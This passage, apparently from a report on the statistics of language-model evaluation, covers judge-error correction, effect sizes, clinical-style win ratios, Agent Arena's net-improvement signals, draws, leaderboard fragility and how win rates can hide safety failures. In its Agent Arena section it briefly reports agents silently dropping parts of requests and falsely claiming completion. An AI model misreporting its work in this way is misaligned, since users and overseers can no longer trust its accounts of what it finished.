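Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. If people prefer a model in half of its comparisons, the judge will count 90% of its wins and 30% of its losses as wins, for a win rate of 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%. With the same error rates, true win rates of 20% and 80% would appear as 42% and 78%, so the judge's mistakes make the models seem closer together.

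This result differs from Soft-Elo's, where hard verdicts pushed models apart, because the example uses the same error rates for both models. Kargi and Salinas found that judges favour stronger models, so when a person votes for the weaker model's answer, the judge will often disagree. This makes q₁ lower for a weak model than for a strong one. Error rates measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, so an evaluator should estimate them separately for each model.

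Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six early models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the sample. The average bias fell to nearly zero, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate most pairs of competing models.

An evaluator could instead use the same human votes to measure the win rate directly. Lee and colleagues' formula shows that, for evenly matched models and a judge equally accurate on wins and losses, the correction is more precise only if the judge matches human votes more than about 85% of the time. The threshold is higher when one model is much stronger than the other. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer.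 Kargi and Salinas' judges agreed with human voters on 72% to 78% of comparisons in which both picked a winner. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval's simpler prompts, so the correction can save human effort where the judging is easy.

### A certain judge and a small margin

Even a perfectly calibrated probability only predicts which answer people will choose. Suppose model A gives the wrong drug dose from the earlier example on one prompt, model B makes the spelling mistake on another, and the answers are otherwise equally good. A has about a 50% chance of winning the first comparison and a 99% chance of winning the second, so its probabilistic win rate is about 75%, although its mistake is far worse.

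In ordinary comparisons, a judge is often more certain when the margin is larger, since a much better answer is usually easier to recognise. Soft-Elo starts from the difference between two scores, which is something like a margin, but it weights the six criteria equally. If a dangerous error lowers an answer's factuality from 10 to 4 and leaves the other five scores unchanged, the average falls by one point. The average also falls by one point if the answer is one point worse on every criterion. With β = 0.5, the better answer has a 62% chance of winning in both cases.

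The curve also limits how much a very bad answer can count. Suppose a model's answers score half a point higher than its opponent's on nine prompts and nine points lower on the tenth. Its ordinary win rate is 90%. With β = 0.5, its probabilistic win rate is 51%, which is much less misleading but still puts the model ahead, even though its answers score 0.45 points lower on average. An evaluator who already has the scores can publish that average next to the win rate.

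## Reporting the difference as an effect size

An evaluator with a score for every answer can calculate several effect sizes from the same data, and these may favor different models, as in the ten-prompt example. Model A beat both B and C by one point on six prompts. On the other four, it lost to B by one point and to C by five.

| Effect size | A over B | C over A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
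| Cohen's d | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Odds ratio for scoring 6 or more | 1 | 6 |
| Probability of superiority, across prompts | 54% | 69.5% |
| Cliff's delta, across prompts | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Mean paired difference / its standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Win rate on the same prompt | 60% | 40% |

### What each number measures

The mean difference is one model's average minus the other's. It is the easiest effect size to interpret when the unit means something outside the test, such as minutes of work saved or tasks completed per hundred. A lead of 1.4 points on a judge's scale means little to someone who hasn't read any of the answers.

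Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures the same lead against the spread of the scores:

d = (average of one model − average of the other) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation is a typical distance between a score and the average, and pooling combines the two models' standard deviations into one. For C and A, d is 1.4 / 1.82, or 0.77. With so few prompts, d tends to be slightly too high. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) also lists a corrected version called Hedges' g, which is 0.74 for C and A.

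Because d has no unit, evaluators can use it to compare results from tests with different scales. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) uses Cohen's kappa as an effect size for a similar purpose, to compare models trained on different datasets by how far each one exceeded chance.

The odds ratio needs a pass mark. If an answer passes with a score of 6 or more, C passes on nine prompts and A on six. Their odds of passing are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the odds ratio is 6. A careless reader could conclude that C passes six times as often, when it passes 1.5 times as often. The pass mark matters too, since a mark of 7 lowers the odds ratio to 2.3. (An Elo gap is a related effect size, the log-odds of winning on a stretched scale.)

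The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other, counting a tie as half. The two answers need not be to the same prompt. Ten answers from C and ten from A make 100 pairs. If C wins 63, ties 13 and loses 24, its probability of superiority is 69.5%. Cliff's delta is the share of wins minus the share of losses, which is 0.39 here. It gives the same information on a scale from −1 to 1.

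Counting ties as half, C wins 69.5% of comparisons across prompts but 40% on the same prompt. A's four worst answers lose 39 of their 40 comparisons with C's answers and tie the other. A's six better answers win 24 comparisons across prompts, lose 24 and tie 12, but each beats C's answer to the same prompt by a point. The figure across prompts mixes the difficulty of the prompts with the quality of the models, so an evaluator who quotes a "probability of superiority" should say which pairs it covers.

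### Converting one into another

If both models' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and the answers are independent, then

probability of superiority = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as either score. This is the simplest version of Thurstone's law run in reverse.

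| Cohen's d | Conventional label | Probability of superiority | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | 56% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | Medium | 64% | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | Large | 71% | 0.43 |

For C over A, the formula gives 71%, close to the actual 69.5%.

Two models' answers to the same prompt are seldom independent, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. The evaluator should then work with the difference on each prompt:

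win rate = Φ(mean paired difference / standard deviation of the paired differences)

The win rate depends strongly on how correlated the two models' scores are. If the scores have equal spreads and a correlation of r, the quantity in brackets is d / √(2(1 − r)). When d is 0.2, the better model wins 56% of comparisons if r is 0 and 67% if r is 0.9. This fits Bakshi and colleagues' finding that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than you would expect from their scores.

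The paired formula also assumes that the score differences are normally distributed. For A over B it gives a win rate of 58%, near the actual 60%. For C over A it gives 67%, far above the actual 40%, because C's six narrow losses and four five-point wins do not follow a normal distribution. An evaluator who has the scores should count the wins instead. The conversion is for published results that give only a mean and a standard deviation, and even then it relies on a guess about the shape of the data.

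### Certain and trivial

Suppose a new version of a model scores 0.02 points higher than the old one on a ten-point scale, averaged over 100,000 prompts, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1 / √100,000, or about 0.003, so the 95% interval runs from 0.014 to 0.026 points. If the versions were equally good, a result this extreme would occur less than once in a billion tests. But the new version wins only 50.8% of comparisons by the paired formula, and hardly any user would notice the improvement.

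C's lead over A is 70 times as large, but with only ten prompts its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 3.6 points, so it could be luck. The result of a significance test depends on both the size of the difference and the number of prompts, which is why Mitra reports effect sizes next to the tests.

Mitra recommends paired tests, which compare the models' results on the same prompts. For pass/fail results, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where one model passes and the other fails. With a pass mark of 6, C passes four prompts that A fails, and A passes one that C fails. Two equally good models would split five such prompts at least this unevenly 38% of the time.

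Cohen's labels, such as "small" and "large", don't settle whether an established difference matters. He proposed them for behavioural research and advised researchers to use them only when they had nothing better. One of his examples of a "small" effect was the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls, and for a "large" one he compared 13- and 18-year-old girls.

In AI evaluation, the label for an effect size can change even if the models stay the same, because d depends on how much scores vary. For example, a new version might score exactly one point higher than the old one on every prompt. If the prompts are similar in difficulty and scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, d is 0.8, a "large" effect. If the evaluator mixes easy and hard prompts and the standard deviation doubles, d is 0.4, below "medium". The new version wins every comparison in both tests. Random errors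 in the judge's scores also widen the spread and shrink d.

The labels also don't reflect how important the measured behavior is. A "small" reduction in how often a coding assistant deletes the wrong file matters more than a "large" improvement in its bullet points.

Medical researchers often set a minimum important difference, the smallest change that patients would care about. People evaluating AI models could estimate this threshold by showing users pairs of answers whose scores differ by one, two or three points and asking whether they would switch models to get the better answer. The amounts of money in Whitfill and Slocum's data could serve the same purpose.

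### How clinical trials count wins

A heart drug might prevent deaths, keep patients out of hospital or relieve their breathlessness. These outcomes have no common unit, so some trials compare patients in pairs on a ranked list of outcomes. Marc Buyse proposed a general form of this method in 2010, and Stuart Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio in 2012.

EMPULSE, a trial published in 2022, gave either the drug empagliflozin or a placebo to 530 people in hospital with acute heart failure. The researchers compared pairs of patients, one on the drug and one on the placebo, over 90 days. They looked first at deaths. If that didn't decide which patient had done better, they looked at who had fewer heart failure events, and then at whose first event came later. Finally, they compared changes on a 100-point symptom questionnaire, where a patient won by improving at least five points more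 than the other and any smaller difference was a tie.

Patients on the drug won 53.9% of the comparisons, lost 39.7% and tied the rest. Trials summarise such results in two ways:

win ratio = wins / losses = 53.9 / 39.7 = 1.36

net benefit = wins − losses = 53.9% − 39.7% = 14.2 percentage points

The win ratio leaves out ties, so it can make a rare advantage look large. A model that wins two comparisons, loses one and ties 997 has a win ratio of 2 and a net benefit of 0.1 percentage points. Net benefit is calculated the same way as Cliff's delta, using whatever rule decides the wins. When ties count as half a win, net benefit is also twice the difference between the win rate and 50%.

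The minimum difference can reverse a comparison between models. Here are C's results against A on the same ten prompts.

| Smallest difference that counts | C wins | A wins | Ties | C's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 6 | 0 | −20 points |
| 2 points | 4 | 0 | 6 | +40 points |

With a two-point minimum, A's narrow wins become ties and C comes out ahead, as it does on average score. A and B tie on every prompt. With a six-point minimum, A and C would tie on every prompt too. An evaluator should therefore set the minimum before seeing the results, based on what users notice or care about.

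A ranked list would suit tasks whose outcomes clearly differ in importance. Suppose an evaluator compares a new coding model with an old one on 200 tasks. For each task, the evaluator first checks whether either model broke a feature that used to work, then whether each model's code completed the task, and finally whether a reviewer scored one answer at least two points higher for readability.

| Deciding outcome | New model wins | Old model wins |
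|---|---|---|
| Left working features intact | 2 | 8 |
| Did the job | 24 | 16 |
| Readability, by at least 2 points | 60 | 40 |
| Total (50 ties) | 86 | 64 |

The new model has a win ratio of 1.34 and a net benefit of 11 percentage points, even though only the new model broke something on eight tasks and only the old model did on two. The ranking of outcomes determines which model wins each comparison, but every win then counts the same. Most of the wins in this example come from the least important outcome, as they did in EMPULSE, where the questionnaire supplied about two thirds of the drug's wins. The evaluator should publish all the rows, because a reader who sees only the total can't tell what the new model is better at.

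### Agent Arena's net improvement

Arena opened Agent Arena in June 2026 to compare agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by searching the web, writing files and running commands. A session can last hundreds of turns, and few users would do the same project twice in order to vote. Agent Arena therefore assigns each session to one model at random instead of holding battles, much as a drug trial assigns patients to treatments, and measures how the work goes (Arena, 2026). Difficult projects and impatient users should then be spread evenly across the models, apart from chance differences.

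The score for each signal is a difference between two averages:

net improvement = average outcome with this model − average outcome with an even mix of all the models

Estimating the even mix's success rate requires a correction because models don't all get the same number of sessions. Suppose three models succeed on 50%, 60% and 70% of tasks, and the best one gets 8,000 of 10,000 sessions while the others get 1,000 each. The plain average over sessions is 67%, but an even mix of the three would succeed 60% of the time, so the best model's net improvement is 10 points rather than 3. Arena corrects for this by weighting each session by the model's share in the even mix divided by its chance of being assigned. It also gives more weight to recent sessions.

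At launch, there were five signals.

| Signal | What Arena measured |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages held more explicit praise than complaint |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after one of its own failed |
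| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

Arena calculates the effect for each signal separately, takes the plain average as the headline score, and adds a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. Scores in the first table ranged from 10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3.

IT之家 reported that in the table for 16–22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with a net improvement of 27.44% ±3.0, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.12% and Gemini 4 Neon with 18.29%. The gap between first and second is 8.3 points. If the second score is about as precise as the first, the interval for that gap is roughly 4 to 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.8-point gap between second and third could easily be due to chance.

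The signal for confirmed success comes closer to measuring completed tasks than the 27.44%, which doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 completes 27% more tasks. IT之家 lists 22.91% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.87% for Qwen4-Max on this signal and calls them success rates. They are more likely leads over the average model, because 8.87% would be an implausibly low success rate for a model with above-average results. If so, of every 100 tasks that users marked, about 23 more ended in approval with Claude Fable 5.2 than with the even mix, which is a mean difference in a unit that a buyer can use.

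### Changes to the scale

Under the original method, a model's score could fall because better models joined. If the average success rate rises from 60% to 65%, a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks drops from +10 to +5. Arena anchored the scores to a set of established models on 18 November to prevent this, according to *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's copy of Arena's changelog. However, an Arena help page updated the same day still describes the old behaviour (Arena, 2026).

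The update also renamed confirmed success "Task Completion", added six narrower indexes for areas such as coding and tool use, and dropped tool hallucination because leading models now rarely make that mistake. Dropping a signal changes the average. If a model's five effects average 20 points and one is zero, removing the zero raises the average to 25. The November figures above include tool hallucination, so they appear to predate the update.

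By 4 December the index used larger numbers. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) put Ergo four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. Arena doesn't calculate the index from battles, so the Elo formula can't convert those four points into a win rate, even though the scores resemble Elo scores.

Two earlier changes corrected a flaw that random assignment couldn't prevent. Steerability originally covered only the turns after a user had corrected the agent. As Arena explains, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. Although sessions are assigned to models at random, a model's own mistakes determined which of its sessions counted. Since 30 September, Steerability has covered every turn that Arena can judge. Bash recovery had the same flaw. On 12 October, Arena replaced it with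 "Bash Reliability", which measures failures per command, and many models' scores shifted.

A similar problem could remain in sessions where Arena replaces the model partway through, which it may do when a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. If these sessions were attributed to the replacement or excluded, an unreliable model would look better than it is.

### What the average hides

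Since the update, the headline score has been the plain average of task completion, praise, steerability and bash reliability. A point of net improvement therefore counts the same on all four, although a failed command that the agent quickly repairs may delay the user by only a few seconds, while the user may lose an afternoon to an unfinished task.

Two models can both have a net improvement of 2% but differ in where they do well. Suppose the first is 20 points above average on task completion and 4 points below on each of the other signals, while the second is 4 points below average on task completion and 4 points above on the rest. Most people with work to finish would want the first. The confidence interval doesn't help here because it accounts for chance in which sessions each model got, not for the choice of weights.

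Equal weights don't give the signals equal influence. If models differ by 30 points on praise and by 3 on bash reliability, praise will mostly determine the ranking. The signals also overlap. A satisfied user may both click "approve" and say thank you, which raises both task completion and praise, and steerability depends partly on the same user's reactions.

Users can approve work without noticing what is missing. Arena found that when a request had several explicit parts, agents left a part incomplete 34% of the time and dropped one without saying so 8% of the time. Arena tracks false claims of completion in an Alignment Index that doesn't feed into the main score. Similarly, Princeton HAL's *Methodology* for testing agent reliability averages consistency, predictability and robustness, but reports safety separately because it is a different kind of quantity.

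Arena publishes the separate signals next to the average, so a buyer can start with task completion and treat the other signals as possible explanations for it. The cost column is also worth checking, because Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more per session. These models took more steps, or their users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

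## What happens when most comparisons are close

Most arenas and judge benchmarks collect only votes, and on many prompts the two answers are about equally good. A win rate averages over these close calls and the clear cases, where one answer really is better:

win rate = (share of close calls × win rate on them) + (share of clear cases × win rate on them)

Suppose 60% of comparisons are close and judges decide them effectively at random, while a model wins 70% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58%. That corresponds to an Elo lead of 56 points, compared with 147 points if only the clear comparisons are counted.

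| Share of close calls | Win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 147 |
| 20% | 66% | 115 |
| 60% | 58% | 56 |
| 90% | 52% | 14 |

Neither model changes from one row to the next. An evaluator could shrink the lead from 115 points to 14 just by replacing difficult coding problems with easy questions, such as what the capital of France is.

The win rate alone isn't enough to calculate how many comparisons were close or how often the model won the others. A model also scores 58% if 80% of comparisons are coin flips and it wins 90% of the rest, or if no comparisons are close and it wins 58% of them. A buyer whose prompts are nearly all difficult would want to know which case applies.

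Coin flips on close comparisons also add noise, which is a good reason to offer judges a tie button. With 500 comparisons, the 95% interval around the 58% win rate is about ±4.3 points. If judges call every close comparison a tie, the expected win rate is still 58%, but the interval narrows to ±2.7 points, because each close comparison then counts as half a win instead of randomly as a win or a loss.

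### What decides a close call

In the 1.8 million Arena battles from 2023 and 2024 that Chen and colleagues started from, voters called a tie 18.7% of the time and chose "both are bad" another 17.0%, so they declined to pick a winner in more than a third of battles. This share is only a rough guide to how common close calls are, since voters also pick winners between nearly equal answers, and one of two bad answers may be much worse than the other.

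Tasks with known answers allow a stricter count of close comparisons. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks, from grade-school mathematics to graduate-level science. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so models had to write out their answers. A judge model then saw a question and two answers, but not the solution, and picked the answer it was more confident was correct. In almost 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong.

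If verdicts on close calls were coin flips, a ranking based on them alone would put about half of all model pairs in the wrong order. Remeli and Hardt tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The ranking from all comparisons disagreed with the ranking by accuracy on about 10% of model pairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.80). The ranking from only the close calls disagreed on 16% (0.68), still far better than chance. Clear cases were more informative where there were enough of them. On grade-school mathematics, using only clear cases cut the disagreement from 7.4% to 3.4%.

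Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model gives its final answer but then repeats the last sentence or invents new questions and answers them. To test whether echo sways a judge, in this case OpenAI's o3, they took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning puzzles, all without echo, and added it to one answer at a time by appending the question and answer three more times.

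| Version shown to the judge | How often it chose answer A |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the judge relied on correctness, and echo made no detectable difference. The judge relied on tidiness only when correctness couldn't separate the two answers.

The tidier answers happened to come from the more accurate model. An automatic check found echo in 98% of the puzzle answers from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B and in none of GPT-4o's. In 47% of the close calls, exactly one answer had it. An evaluator who discards close calls as noise therefore loses information about which model is more accurate.

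But this works only if the untidy models are also the inaccurate ones. A developer could train a model to stop repeating itself without making it any better at puzzles, and Remeli and Hardt didn't test models that had been tuned to win comparisons. They also left out models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, although adding such models back on the mathematics benchmark lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. It is unknown whether close comparisons are as informative on open-ended requests, such as letters of condolence.

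Tie-breakers affect the measured distance between models more than their ranking. The model in the first example wins 70% of the clear cases. If it also wins 55% of the close calls because its answers are tidier, its lead grows from 56 Elo points to 78. If it wins only 40% of the close calls, its lead falls to 14.

Comparing answers also helped three of the four judges that couldn't do the task themselves. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% correctly. When it marked answers one at a time as right or wrong, the resulting ranking disagreed with true accuracy on 38% of model pairs. That fell to 20% when it compared answers. The exception, Gemma 3 27B, accepted 91% of the attempted answers it marked, but it rejected the weakest models' answers far more often than the strongest models', so its marks still produced a good ranking.

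### Does a draw mean the models are equal?

A rating system such as Elo treats a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, and moves their ratings closer together. But the draw could instead mean that the prompt was too easy to show which model is better. For example, if a user asks for 7 × 8, a strong model and a weak one will both answer 56.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three public sets of Arena votes: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web, and 30,000 between models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. They went through each set in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted draws but did not update the ratings after them.

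Skipping the rating updates for draws improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching Xbox players, to 3.0% for Elo. These gains are relative, and small in absolute terms. With Elo on the web-search battles, for example, the share of correct predictions rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain came from leaving out draws, not from using fewer votes.

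They then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the prompts from 3,000 text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. At most other difficulty and subjectivity ratings, draws were about as common as usual. The gap between the two models' own ratings had little effect on how often they drew. Draws were rarer only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

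Tang and colleagues conclude that draws reflect the prompt more than the models. The evidence on prompts supports this only at the extremes of the scale, which leaves most draws unexplained. The evidence on rating gaps is weaker than it looks, because Davidson's standard formula for ties also predicts that draws depend only slightly on the gap. If equal models draw 33% of the time, the formula predicts that models 200 points apart still draw 30% of the time. Draws probably depend more on how similar two models' answers are than on how close their ratings are, since versions of the same model tie unusually often.

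Whether a score should count draws depends on what it is meant to predict. Scores that ignore draws predict the next vote at least slightly better, but a customer who wants to know how often a more expensive model would make a noticeable difference also needs to know how often the models draw. Publishing the share of draws alongside the win rate on the remaining prompts would serve both purposes and show how much draws shrink the overall lead.

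### Two good answers or two bad ones

A draw can also hide whether both answers were good or both were useless. Chen and colleagues describe a voter with a threshold r, the lowest quality that the voter will accept:

voter chooses "both are bad" if the better answer's quality is below r

Suppose two models' answers deserve scores of 6 and 5. A voter whose threshold is 4 picks the first answer, while a voter whose threshold is 7 rejects both. The difference between the answers is one point for both voters. If both models later improve by three points, the difference is still one point, and you can't tell that either model has improved from a record of which answer won.

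On Arena, models improved so much between May 2023 and August 2024 that a typical one from the last month would score about 78% against a typical one from the first. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, because users' standards rose about as fast as the models improved.

As voters grew harsher toward the same pairs of models, they rejected both models more often and picked a winner less often, while the share of ties hardly moved. This can shrink Elo gaps, because a rejection usually counts as half a win for each model, as it does in Chen and colleagues' ratings. Suppose voters pick a winner in 70% of comparisons and choose the stronger model in two thirds of those. Its win rate is 61.7%, a lead of 83 Elo points. If stricter voters pick a winner in only 56% of comparisons, the lead falls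 to 66 points, even though they still choose the stronger model two thirds of the time when they pick a winner.

Chen and colleagues propose that arenas keep some old, unchanged models in circulation as a reference. If rejections rise for all of these models at once, the voters have changed, not the models. They tested the idea on 18 unchanged models that voters had judged often. Rejections on these models' pairs rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend on pairs that didn't involve the model in question reduced the rise to 0.19 points a month.

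An arena could also ask voters in each comparison which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable. The preferences would rank the models, and the acceptability ratings would show whether the top model is good enough to use. The forced-choice votes that Arena added in May 2026 record only preferences.

The study's votes can't show whether people raised their thresholds or became better at spotting mistakes, and the data stop in August 2024. Evaluators also shouldn't remove every change in standards. If people now rely on AI for harder work, an answer that was acceptable in 2023 may no longer be good enough for them, and a developer would want to know that.

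### Favouring prompts that separate the models

If close comparisons make a model's lead look smaller, an evaluator might want to spend more of the budget on prompts where the models' answers differ. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) proposed an early method for finding such prompts before anyone votes.

A language model usually writes a different answer each time it gets the same prompt. In one study, people compared five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, with a fresh summary from each of two models in every pair. They consistently picked the same model for only 46% of the articles. For the rest, the winner depended on which summaries they saw.

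Their measure, separability, compares the variation within each model with the difference between the models. The evaluator collects five answers from each model and uses a program to score how similar any two answers are, from 0 to 1. Then

separability = the higher of the two models' average similarity to itself − average similarity between the models

Suppose one model's summaries have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another, the other model's have 0.7, and the average similarity between the two models' summaries is 0.3. Separability is 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, and a voter can easily tell the models apart. If the similarity between the models were 0.85, separability would be only 0.05. The formula uses the higher self-similarity because one consistent model is enough to make the two sets of answers distinguishable.

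Ghosh and colleagues checked the measure with 600 sets of ratings. In each set, one person judged five pairs of summaries of the same text, and the set counted as inconsistent if the person preferred each model at least once. Most sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or less, but fewer than half were at around 0.4. Judge models showed a similar pattern. Separability also depended on which models were being compared, so a prompt that is useless for one pair of models may be useful for another.

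They then used separability to weight votes in a sequential Elo rating, multiplying the size of each update by

2 / (1 + e^(−6 × (separability − 0.4)))

A vote at 0.4 keeps its usual weight. A vote at 0.7 counts 1.7 times as much and a vote at 0.1 counts 0.28 times as much, a sixfold difference. In a small trial, the weighted ratings put the models closer together, even though the method gives close calls less weight. This can happen because the weights don't depend on which model won, so the gap shrinks if the stronger model does less well on the prompts that now count more.

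Ghosh and colleagues advise against discarding prompts with low separability, because they can still contain valuable information. Remeli and Hardt's ranking from close calls supports that advice. Another problem is that favouring some prompts changes the shares in the mixture formula, so the result no longer estimates how often an ordinary user would prefer each model. The method could also give too little weight to a rare dangerous answer, because a program that measures similarity would rate two long answers as almost identical if they differed only in the dose of a drug.

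Separability is more useful for deciding where to collect votes than for deciding how much each vote should count. An evaluator could sort prompts into bands of low, medium and high separability, collect more votes in the higher bands, and weight each band's results by its share of real use. The final win rate would still reflect ordinary use, and fewer votes would go to pairs that nobody can tell apart. The evaluator would have to generate ten answers per prompt instead of two.

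### How two votes can change first place

When the top models are nearly equal, a handful of votes can decide which one ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they needed to remove only two.

The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, one of them lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 judge the answers, and it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. Removing these two votes made the top two models change places.

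Upsets have the most influence because a Bradley–Terry fit responds to the difference between the result and the prediction. If we hold the other models' scores fixed, removing one loss raises a model's score by roughly

P / (sum of P × (1 − P) over all its comparisons)

where P is the predicted chance that the model would win. Suppose a model has 4,000 votes and P × (1 − P) averages 0.2, so the sum is 800. Removing a loss that the model had a 95% chance of avoiding raises its score by 0.95 / 800, which is about 0.2 Elo points. Two such upsets are worth 0.4 points. They can change the leader only if the lead is smaller than that, while the 95% interval for a score based on those votes is about ±12 points.

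So the result reflects how close the models were more than the power of any one vote. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the data, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to drop 63. In a similar ranking of NBA teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games also changed the top team.

The two votes whose removal changed the leader are also a worst case, because an algorithm chose them for their effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In a rival analysis of the same data, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026), changing the leader took five dropped votes or three reversed votes.

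The MT-Bench ranking was much more robust, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. MT-Bench has 80 carefully written questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and more expert judges explain the robustness. Both may help, but MT-Bench ranked only six models, and wider gaps between them would have the same effect.

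### Reporting a range of ranks

A table can avoid implying that a tiny lead is settled by giving each model a range of ranks, as Arena does. Its formulas use the limits of each model's confidence interval:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Here is how that works for four models.

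| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 1,500 | 1,492–1,508 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Fir | 1,494 | 1,488–1,500 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Hazel | 1,485 | 1,480–1,490 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Larch | 1,470 | 1,464–1,476 | 4 | 4 |

Elm has the highest score, but Fir could also be first. Hazel could be second or third, and only Larch has a settled rank. If a few votes moved Fir just ahead of Elm, the two would swap ranks, but each model's range of possible ranks would still include first place.

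Ranges are more stable than single ranks, though they can also change abruptly. Hazel does not share first place because its upper limit is two points below Elm's lower limit, and a few more votes could close that gap. In the Chatbot Arena data, Huang and colleagues had to drop 29 votes, instead of two, to change which models shared first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested how many changes it took for one model to overtake another by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. Across their datasets, this took about 13 times as many changes, on average, as swapping two ranks.

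Arena's rule is also conservative. If two scores each have an interval of ±5 points and independent errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 10 points, but a direct test of the difference would detect a gap of about 7. An evaluator comparing one particular pair should therefore publish an interval for the difference between the two scores.

Two models' ranges can overlap because voters can't tell their answers apart, or because one model is much better at coding while the other is much better at writing letters. In both cases, the models could split their comparisons evenly. A high share of ties would suggest the first explanation, and separate win rates for coding and writing would reveal the second.

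## How pairwise preference can hide safety differences

In an invented example, an evaluator compares two models, A and B, on 1,000 prompts. On 980 of them, both answers are safe and the judge chooses by tone, picking A 55% of the time. On the other 20, exactly one answer is dangerous, and the judge always picks the safe one.

| Prompts | Number | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers safe | 980 | 539 | 441 |
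| Only A's answer dangerous | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Only B's answer dangerous | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 541 | 459 |

A's win rate is 54.1%, a lead of 29 Elo points, so A ranks first. But A also has a higher failure rate, the share of answers that are dangerous, at 1.8% compared with 0.2% for B.

The judge made no mistakes, but the safety difference is hidden when the evaluator adds up the verdicts, because a win on tone counts as much as a win on safety. If the 20 dangerous answers had been split evenly between the models, A's win rate would have been 54.9%. Giving nine times as many dangerous answers as B therefore lowers A's win rate by only 0.8 percentage points. As in the ten-prompt example, more prompts wouldn't help. Soft labels wouldn't help with the 20 dangerous prompts either, since a judge who is certain that the safe answer is better already gives it a probability of 1.

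A has 98 more wins than B on tone and 16 fewer on safety. B would come out ahead only if each safety verdict counted more than six times as much as a tone verdict. Many people would give a dangerous answer far more weight than that.

A would stay ahead even if it won only 51% of the safe comparisons. Even a model that gave dangerous answers to one prompt in ten would have a win rate above 50% against an opponent that gave none, if it won 56% of the other comparisons.

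### When judges prefer the less safe answer

A judge can also pick the dangerous answer, which is a separate problem that calls for a better judge. If the judge in the example chose the dangerous answer on all 20 prompts, A's win rate would be 55.7%. A perfect judge would lower that by only 1.6 points, so a better judge does little to correct the ranking when dangerous answers are rare.

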